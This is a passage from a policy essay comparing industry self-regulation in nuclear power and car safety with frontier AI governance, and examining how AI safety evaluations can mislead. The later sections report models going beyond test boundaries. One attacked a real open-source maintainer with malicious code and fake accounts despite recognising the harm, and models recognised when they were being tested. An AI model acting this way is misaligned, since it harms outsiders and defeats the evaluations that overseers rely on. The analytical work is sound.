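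2. INPO sends its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the power companies own together, and the results affect what each company pays.
3. If a company doesn't respond, INPO can go to its board of directors and finally suspend its membership.
4. If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the company hasn't told the NRC, INPO makes sure that the NRC finds out. King and Lenox mention two occasions when INPO passed its own assessment to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

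The industry's results are good. At the end of 2024 the typical American nuclear plant was able to supply more than 93 per cent of its maximum output, and radiation doses and workplace accidents were close to their lowest levels ever. But emergency reactor shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years, and INPO says its goal of halving the number of serious equipment and operating problems by 2030 is "proving to be challenging".

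It is much harder to say how much of this INPO achieved. All the plants joined at about the same time, so unlike in the chemical industry, there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also changed its approach after Three Mile Island, and plant owners had a commercial reason to prevent breakdowns because plants earn more when they run for longer. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade body, NEI, lists the companies' own safety culture, a strong regulator and INPO among the causes. Jeff Place of INPO gave the power companies "the bulk of the credit" in an American Nuclear Society interview, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

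The output figure is also a weak measure of safety. A reactor can run for years without interruption while a dangerous fault develops, and meltdowns are so rare that even decades without one can't show how much the risk has fallen.

### What the neighbours can't read

INPO doesn't publish its scores or its reports on individual plants, so people who live beside a reactor can't find out how INPO's inspectors rated it. The owners of every other reactor, however, have a chance to discuss the evaluations.

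Secrecy has also affected what the regulator publishes. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC did not issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. In February 1990, NRC staff dropped a draft notice about badly adjusted relief valves at three plants after INPO sent out its own warning. Every operator learned of the problem, but the public never got a notice explaining it. These cases were a small share of the roughly 90 notices the NRC issued each year, and companies still had to report the events publicly. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless of what INPO had sent.

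GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But in 1982 the NRC had cut one type of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. If the industry's inspectors miss something, there is less chance that anyone else will catch it.

INPO argues that publicity would make staff less candid and would push companies to defend themselves instead of looking for improvements. This is plausible for interviews with a control room crew, but it is a weaker reason to hide the final score, since the company's rivals and insurer already use that score to put pressure on it. Nobody has tested what would happen if INPO published the scores and kept the interviews private.

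### When insurers test the cars

American car insurers pay for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), and they save money when fewer people are hurt. The IIHS buys cars from dealers, crashes them and publishes ratings from good to poor. It can't stop anyone from selling a car with a poor rating, but buyers can see the ratings and carmakers advertise the good ones. Federal law separately sets minimum safety requirements for every car.

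IIHS began its ratings in 1995 with a test in which 40 per cent of the car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles an hour. Once most new cars did well, the test no longer distinguished between them. In 2012 IIHS added a harder test, in which only the outer quarter of the front, on the driver's side, hits the barrier. Of the first 11 cars tested, all fairly expensive models, only three earned one of the top two ratings.

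Carmakers responded quickly, but some strengthened only the side that IIHS was testing. In 2016 IIHS ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles with good ratings for the driver's side. Only one would have earned a good rating there. IIHS then began to rate the passenger's side too. Engineers had designed for the test procedure, as they did with Europe's emissions tests, but IIHS could correct the problem without a vote of carmakers or governments.

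The ratings also match the results of real crashes. IIHS researchers estimated that when another vehicle hit the driver's side, drivers of cars rated good in the original side-impact test were 70 per cent less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. They allowed for the driver's age and sex and the car's type and weight. Careful drivers may still prefer highly rated cars, and IIHS was assessing its own test, but a difference this large is unlikely to come only from who was driving. For the harder front test of 2012, the difference in frontal crashes was only 12 per cent, perhaps because earlier tests had already led carmakers to fix the worst weaknesses.

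### Penalties, shared losses and a regulator

Comparing chemicals with nuclear power suggests that a code needs penalties. King and Lenox concluded roughly this, and added that the penalties should come from "informed outsiders", because a trade association has legal and practical reasons to be lenient with its members. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an essay for the Tuck School of Business, that effective programmes rely on impartial checks and on either pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

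IIHS has no members to expel and no power to fine anyone, yet carmakers redesign their cars to do well in its crash tests. Its ratings work without formal penalties because they measure the harm directly, carmakers don't pay for them, and customers can act on them. Responsible Care had none of these advantages, and outside certification didn't provide them.

Shared liability may explain why nuclear operators were willing to give INPO so much power. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owners of all American reactors have to contribute if an accident at one of them causes more damage than its own insurance covers. The blogger Jack Devanney calls this a "suicide pact" and argues that it made the operators create INPO. His argument has some merit, because an owner who will have to pay for a neighbour's accident has good reason to want the neighbour inspected. But the arrangement existed before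 Three Mile Island and hadn't produced an inspectorate. Devanney himself says the owners understood what it meant only after the accident.

The regulator probably mattered as well. INPO can threaten to report a stubborn company to the NRC, which can close its plant. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports that the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which considered a similar body for offshore drilling, noted that the nuclear and drilling industries both depend entirely on government permission to operate. Chemical plants have regulators too, but Responsible Care asked for things that no law required, so regulators could not enforce its code.

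Three programmes are too few to show which of these differences was decisive, because nuclear power differs from chemicals in nearly all of them. INPO has 22 members, while the chemical association had about 180 among some 1,500 firms. Regulated power companies also competed less with one another, so they could more safely tell each other about their mistakes. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* pointed out that competition law and trade secrets would be bigger obstacles for oil companies trying to copy INPO. A serious accident can destroy a reactor worth billions, while a chemical plant that releases slightly too much solvent every year may lose nothing. Nuclear operators might therefore have improved a good deal even under a code as loose as Responsible Care.

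## Who is writing the standards for frontier AI?

On 29 September 2026 President Trump told reporters that America's leading AI companies were "really going to be policing each other". Six of them had just signed a voluntary agreement at the White House on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the chip designer Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. The agreement is called both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.

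The accord followed several embarrassing incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models, during tests, got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments.

### Each company sets its own minimum

According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company that trains and releases frontier models should have four layers of control:

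1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside assesses whether the controls work.
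4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers.

The accord gave no dates. The White House published some on 3 December, after its AI task force met the companies, with xAI now represented by its parent, SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five:

| What each company has agreed to do | By the end of |
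|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside | December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for its technical controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene the board committee to check compliance | January 2027 |

All of this is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. A company may also hire its auditor a month before it has written the standards the auditor will apply.

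The companies also write the content. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company leaders had drafted the principles. The minimum standards due in January are internal. If one company requires its controls to catch 99 out of 100 attempts by a model to break into another system, and a second requires 60, an honest auditor could pass both. The chemical industry's Responsible Care code had the same weakness, and outside certification did not fix it.

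The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards and best practices. Those meetings could produce an industry-led standard in the ordinary sense, with one text for everybody. The six companies would then have to decide how to settle disagreements, and a unanimity rule would give the least willing company a veto.

Duball found no enforcement mechanism for the commitments described in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump argued that outsiders would struggle to examine such complex models. The European Commission has similarly argued that technical standards need industry's knowledge. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center replied to Trump that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

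The signatories and their allies disagree about whether the accord is enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Londono, of the Cato Institute, which generally favours less regulation, welcomed the move towards self-regulation as "in many ways a positive step" but thought it did not answer other questions about governing frontier AI (2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

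### A review that nobody outside can read

An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would share their most advanced models with the federal government up to 30 days before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

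An earlier draft had asked for 90 days. Little changed apart from the shorter period, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. The change moved the policy towards the companies, but Carpenter and Moss would also want evidence that the industry caused it before calling it capture. Craig McDonogh, a consultant cited by PPC Land, said that Trump put off signing after pushback from industry and from Sacks. Trump himself told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Fortune, 2026). Both accounts may be true, since industry can lobby a president effectively by warning him about China.

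In August the White House announced that the framework was complete, but it would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Outsiders can read most standards and judge whether they are weak, but they cannot tell whether this review resembles the toy standard's laboratory tests or an online shop's questionnaire.

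The government has shown that it can compel developers as well as ask them to cooperate. In June it used export controls to take two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market, then worked with the company to strengthen the models' security before they became available again, according to Fortune (2026). Developers may therefore not feel free to refuse a voluntary review. But they can't know what would trigger another withdrawal, so the threat gives them little guidance on what to build or test. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI safety, wants Congress or the president to formalize such a power. He told CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, that the government must be able to block systems that pose an unacceptable risk to national security.

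### California holds companies to their own promises

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which the governor signed in September 2025, also lets developers write most of the content but attaches penalties. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, publish a summary of their assessments when they release a new frontier model, and report serious safety incidents to the state.

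The law does not define how much risk is acceptable, but the state can seek up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. This makes the company's promises more believable, but it also gives its lawyers a reason to keep those promises vague. A developer that promises to test every new model for 30 days can be fined for stopping after 20, but one that promises "appropriate testing" probably can't. The penalty is also small for companies of this size, since one violation costs a developer at the $500 million threshold at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

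SB 53 requires each framework to explain how the company takes account of national and international standards and agreed industry best practices. Whoever writes those documents therefore influences what the law requires.

The Frontier Model Forum is an obvious candidate to write standards for frontier AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It publishes advice on subjects such as safety evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies, or whether its safeguards hold. Its members are the firms that would have to follow the advice, so a standard based on it would be industry-led.

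NIST, the federal standards agency, offers an alternative. Its draft guidance *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) advises developers to estimate, before they release a model, how much it could help someone carry out an attack, and to hold the model back until they have dealt with the risk. Because a public agency wrote the guidance, its reasoning is easier to examine, and anyone could comment on the draft. But the guidance is voluntary, and it leaves developers to decide how much risk is too much, which is the question on which they are most likely to differ.

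### Europe has one set of rules for models and another for their uses

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets out the main duties, but the detail comes from two very different processes that people often confuse. Harmonised standards cover high-risk systems, meaning AI used in areas such as recruitment, education or critical infrastructure, while a Code of Practice covers general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. If a company builds a recruitment tool on that model, the harmonised standards apply to the tool and the Code applies to the model.

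A recruitment tool can therefore meet every harmonised standard even if the model inside it has dangerous abilities that those standards don't cover. The Code matters more for frontier AI, although most of the argument about industry influence has been about the standards.

In May 2023, the Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the harmonised standards. Their joint committee, JTC 21, was supposed to deliver them in 2025 but fell behind, partly because of a dispute over an existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001. American companies pushed to adopt that standard, according to an expert who spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory. A Microsoft employee had edited both ISO/IEC 42001 and the corresponding European text. But ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation runs itself, while the AI Act regulates products. The dispute delayed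 work on the European text by more than a year.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of changes to reduce the burden of digital rules on business, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The package would postpone the high-risk duties, largely because the standards weren't ready. In 2026 the EU delayed those duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys.

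The committee's delay thus delayed the law, which suits any firm that dislikes the AI Act. Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected large technology companies of stalling on purpose. The companies may have done so, but they also had another reason to fight for ISO/IEC 42001, since a firm that sells worldwide would rather follow one standard than two.

Independent experts, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice, and almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part. But the developers also had workshops with the chairs that nobody else could attend. Corporate Europe Observatory considered this process at least as friendly to industry as the standards committee, and quoted a participant as saying that "no model will be forced to comply" with the Code.

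Signing the Code is voluntary, as the participant said, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's mandatory duties. When the Commission published the final Code in July 2025, Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta's refusal would be hard to explain if the developers had simply dictated the text, although the Code could still have suited the others.

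The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. As in California, each signatory writes its own framework for assessing risk and defines the levels of risk it would consider unacceptable. But the Commission can judge whether the framework is adequate, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the fine could reach $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. A regulator that can reject a company's own standard has much more influence over that standard than one that can only punish the company for breaking it, provided the regulator has staff who can tell a good framework from a bad one.

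### Seventy-eight seats out of 143

The best-known figure on industry influence over AI standards comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, which found that 55 per cent of the identified members of JTC 21 worked for companies or consultancies. JTC 21 doesn't publish its membership, so the researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, and added others who were named in those people's posts or appeared in speakers' profiles. They found 143 people, of whom 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

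The Commission told the researchers that more than 200 experts were involved. If there were exactly 200, the researchers missed 57 of them, and the true share for companies and consultancies could be from 39 to 68 per cent. The researchers saw no reason to expect a bias in who advertised their membership, but consultants may be more likely than civil servants to mention it on LinkedIn because it helps them attract clients. Still, the Commission acknowledged that industry held the majority, so the exact percentage matters little to the argument.

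The Commission added that there were clearly more experts from civil society than for other safety laws. It also said in its written answers (European Commission, 2025) that it wanted standards to cover every requirement of the Act, including where international standards fell short.

Counting all 78 people as one side overlooks differences in what their employers want. The company members include staff of DEKRA, a testing and certification company that would presumably gain from a standard requiring more testing. Others work for medical device makers, which may buy AI more often than they sell it. More than half of the company members represented European firms and nearly a quarter American ones.

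In other ways the count understates the influence of the largest firms. One expert described people from seven countries raising their hands to make much the same point, and all of them turned out to have the same line manager. A company with offices in several countries can join several national standards bodies, whose delegations vote on drafts. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three of these delegations. A delegation's leader has to present the position its national committee has agreed, but can influence that position while the committee is discussing it. The groups that EU law designates to speak for consumers, workers, small firms and the environment can join the discussion but can't vote.

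National committees are no more balanced. Of the Dutch committee's 52 listed members, 30 came from industry, and only two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. Membership is also a poor guide to who does the work. An officer of one national AI committee estimated that about 20 people kept track of the drafts and at most five wrote them. If three of those five worked for the same company, it would hardly matter who held the other hundred seats.

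A large majority therefore shows that companies have the opportunity to shape a standard, but not what they did with it. Earlier cases suggest that majorities are a poor guide to the result. Most participants in the IETF worked for private firms when it refused the banks' request for a form of encryption that they could read. Certificate issuers outnumbered browser makers five to one in the forum that cut certificate lifetimes to 47 days. Europe's carmakers had no votes on emissions tests whose results drifted far from emissions on the road.

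International AI standards defined risk in a way that would have let a company weigh harm to people's rights against "opportunity and profit". Members of JTC 21, the European committee, challenged this definition, which nobody had done at the international level, according to one expert who worked on both committees. The Commission confirmed that the definition did not fit the AI Act. JTC 21 also agreed to go through ISO/IEC 42001 line by line and depart from it where the law required. An industry majority did not prevent either step, probably because companies wanted legal protection that a standard falling short of the Act would not have given them.

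To find out whether companies weakened a standard, one would need to compare the drafts they submitted with the final text and see who proposed and opposed each change, but secrecy makes this difficult. In July 2025 a non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's institutions, that the Commission had not made CEN and CENELEC disclose who sat on the committee and whom they represented. According to the Ombudsman's letter opening an inquiry, the organisation also objected to unpublished minutes and the dominance of large technology companies, and wanted the working documents made public.

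The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps. That conclusion concerns the Commission's conduct, and a standard can be weak even when its committee follows every procedure, as the accessibility guidelines were for people with learning disabilities.

### Rules that are too weak, or too hard on small firms

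Most accusations of capture in AI policy concern rules that are too lenient. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy, who worried mainly that industry would bring about no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Agenda-setting, or influencing which issues policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, and industry's influence on academic research in 10.

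These 17 interviews show what informed people suspect, but they can't establish how often it happens. They do identify a kind of influence that a count of committee seats would miss. If companies persuade a government that a standard should cover a developer's internal controls, they have less need to argue about how dangerous a model may be, because nobody will ask the committee that question.

Sacks makes the opposite accusation, calling Amodei's plan for frontier developers "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which Amodei set out the plan that November, proposes legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the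 next one. Sacks's charge fits Stigler's theory, in which strict rules can protect established firms.

Some parts of the plan could have that effect. If the assessments and evaluators cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2 per cent of it on them, and a company with $100 million would spend 20 per cent. Anthropic already does much of this work, so its costs would probably rise less than a newcomer's. Lawmakers could reduce the problem with an exemption like the revenue threshold in SB 53, though a firm would then face the full cost as soon as it grew large enough to compete.

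The waiting period, by contrast, would most hurt whichever company had the strongest model, because its competitors could use the time to catch up. It would therefore be a poor choice for a company at or near the front that wanted to raise its rivals' costs. Amodei might have several motives, and outsiders can't settle the matter by guessing at them. Sacks would have a stronger case if he could show that the plan as a whole burdens Anthropic less than it burdens the companies trying to overtake it.

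Small firms have a clearer grievance in Europe. They pay to join a national standards body, and their experts must then follow years of meetings that a multinational can cover with several full-time staff. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that internationally compatible standards are most useful to companies operating in several jurisdictions. He also thought a company could "tick all the boxes" of a standard about reducing bias and still sell a biased system. Such a standard could burden a small firm with paperwork without making the public safer.

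## Can an AI model pass a safety evaluation without being safe?

Shrishak's warning about ticking all the boxes also applies to tests for dangerous abilities. California's law, Europe's Code of Practice and the White House accord let developers decide much of what they test for and which results count as dangerous. A developer can therefore influence the outcome of a safety evaluation without falsifying anything.

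### From a danger to a decision

A model can pass every test in its developer's safety policy and still have a dangerous ability that the policy leaves out. Developers have to decide which dangers to look for, and many publish a policy listing the abilities they would consider too dangerous without extra protection, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) pointed out that OpenAI's December 2023 policy did not cover scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer didn't intend, although later models raised that concern.

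The developer then builds or borrows a set of tasks. In 2025 OpenAI tested its o3 model on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problem-solving in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59 per cent, the same as an older model, o1. The test's makers later gave both models a harder version that required picking every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent while o1 scored 35. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that the easier version may have been unable to detect the improvement. OpenAI did nothing improper, since the makers recommended the harder version only after OpenAI had published its results.

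Next, the developer tries to draw out the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. It chooses the tools, the wording of the instructions, the time allowed and the number of attempts. Too little effort makes a capable model look weak. The developer also decides whether to switch off the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests. Leaving them on lowers the score and hides what the model could do for someone who got around them, as McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025).

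The developer compares the score with a threshold, which it has usually written itself. At OpenAI, a model can reach the "Critical" level for hacking by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Reasonable people could disagree about how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a "hardened" one must be.

How safe a model appears also depends on what it is compared with. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the others, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

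Finally, the developer decides what to do. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for its forthcoming GPT-6 Astra, a conclusion that leads to stronger precautions. Another company with the same results might have concluded, just as honestly, that nothing had yet proved the model dangerous, and left its precautions as they were.

### How a second attempt turns a pass into a fail

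The number of attempts alone can decide an evaluation's result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to attack. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

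Suppose the model's true chance of success is 30 per cent, and a developer's policy treats a model as dangerous if it is more likely than not to complete the attack. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance of success in one attempt and n is the number of attempts. With one attempt, the chance is 30 per cent and the model passes. With two, it is 51 per cent and the same model fails. With ten, it is 97 per cent.

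The right number of attempts depends on the attack. If a failed attempt would alert the victim, one or two may be realistic. A criminal who can try again unnoticed will probably do so, especially if each attempt costs only a few hundred dollars. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but a model that always gets stuck at the same step gains less from trying again.

Ten runs are also too few to measure the success rate precisely. A result of 3 in 10 is consistent with a true rate from about 7 to 65 per cent. At 65 per cent, the model would fail the developer's policy if allowed a single attempt, but at 7 per cent it would fail only if allowed ten.

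### Publishing the best score

A developer that tests several versions of a model can also choose which score to publish. Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard, shows people two anonymous answers to the same question and asks which is better. It scores models on their wins and losses, adjusted for the strength of their opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test many unpublished versions of a model and reveal only the best score. Among models tested between January and March 2025, it identified 27 unpublished versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. It found none from academic laboratories.

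Testing many versions can raise the published score even if all of them are equally good. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the site. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, a gap that could fit four models from other companies or laboratories on the leaderboard. The difference is unsurprising, because each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. But a company that can hide its lower scores benefits from the error every time. If chance gives the scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical copies will on average score about 20 points too high.

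Most of these researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised and has its own models on the site. They disclosed this, and the result for the identical copies doesn't depend on their opinion of their rivals.

Chatbot Arena measures people's preferences between answers, which have little to do with safety, but selecting the best-scoring version of a model could distort a safety evaluation in the same way. Suppose a developer tests five versions of a model for a dangerous ability, then releases the one with the lowest score and reports that score. If the versions really differ in that ability, this is a sensible choice. If the scores differ mostly by chance, the released model is more dangerous than its reported score suggests.

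### When a model recognises the test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise an emissions test, but AI models can learn to recognise safety evaluations without anyone intending it. This makes both good and bad results harder to interpret.

The best evidence comes from a July 2026 test in which AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's safeguards against hacking off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. In its written reasoning, the model described the maintainer as part of the simulation. AISI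 (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident offline for AISI. They took the model's own summary of its work from just before the attack, added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would hurt anyone.

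After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Questions alone would not have revealed the problem, much as the payment card questionnaire can miss a shop's security flaws. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they had answered that it would cause harm, although for some this depended on how the researchers worded the question.

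Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
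| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 may have scored zero for different reasons. GPT-5.5's written reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, so it might attack where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned, as one would hope, that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. But Mythos 5 considered that its behaviour might be being tested in only 2 per cent of runs, and Anthropic's newer models did so much more often. The researchers therefore couldn't tell whether the newer models behave better or are just better at recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation.

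A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is. Gooding notes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI had praised Astra for "respecting task boundaries", which its attack rate of 32 per cent seems to refute. But in 89 per cent of runs Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, and it might have acted differently on the real internet. Its attacks still went beyond its instructions, even if everything was simulated. In July, Mythos 5 had called a real person simulated, so AISI's researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence whatever the model writes about its surroundings.

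These findings rely heavily on what the models wrote about themselves, which nobody can fully verify, and all the exercises involved hacking. A good result in one area is weak evidence about another. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) reports no confirmed case of research sabotage in tests of four models.

### Tests that wear out in months

American insurers used their original frontal crash test for 17 years before adding a harder one. AISI's hacking tests become outdated much faster. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a test network called The Last Ones. That network was small and weakly defended, so AISI built harder ones with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

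Zero Energy, the hardest cybersecurity test from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), is much better protected than the others and has no deliberately planted way in. Experts spent five months building it, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had compromised it in every completed run, 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

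The test was easier than AISI intended. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a configuration error let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The models' safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching, and AISI had disabled a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation. But GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest the test was still difficult. A GPT-6.2 Astra run typically took about 15 hours and cost about $168.

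Another evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by the security company Irregular, had found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI's configuration error might explain why the results differ, as could the choice of targets or the time allowed. Two competent testers can therefore reach different conclusions about the same model, and whether it meets OpenAI's definition of Critical depends heavily on whose idea of "hardened" one accepts.

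Once a model gets full marks, a test can't show how much better the next model is. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of how well models exploit software flaws, but only 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may have been harder, or the model may have learned about some of the older ones in training.

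Tests of safeguards can also become less informative over time, but with these tests the danger is false reassurance. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's own collection of attempts to get past the safeguards against hacking, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 59 per cent. Roughly one request in twelve still got through. However, if a developer trains its model to resist the known attempts, the score may rise faster than the model's resistance to new ones.

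### Better reports and secret questions

STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, would make many of the developer's choices visible. They consulted 23 experts, some from AI companies, and drew up 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological tests of AI models. A report should give the number of runs, the safeguards that were active, the elicitation methods and the results that would have led to a different conclusion. If publishing some details might help an attacker, the developer can instead give them to an independent body, which confirms in the report that it has seen them.

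Reed and colleagues, who had all helped write STREAM, checked the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against its criteria. There were seven criteria that none of the three reports met even partly. For example, none included a sample question or fully explained the elicitation. The developers had published the reports before STREAM existed, but they were among the most detailed reports of their time.

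A reporting standard helps readers notice when a model had only one attempt, but it doesn't require the developer to allow more. STREAM covers the quality of the report, not the quality of the test. The maker of the medicine bottle described earlier could document its cap-twisting machine perfectly and still sell a cap that a child can bite off.

Keeping the questions secret makes it harder to train a model on the answers. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are good, and a developer can still prepare for the general style of the test. The questions on Chatbot Arena change constantly, yet *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can become overfitted to the formats and subjects that are popular there. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a closely related test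 rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefit on other tasks.

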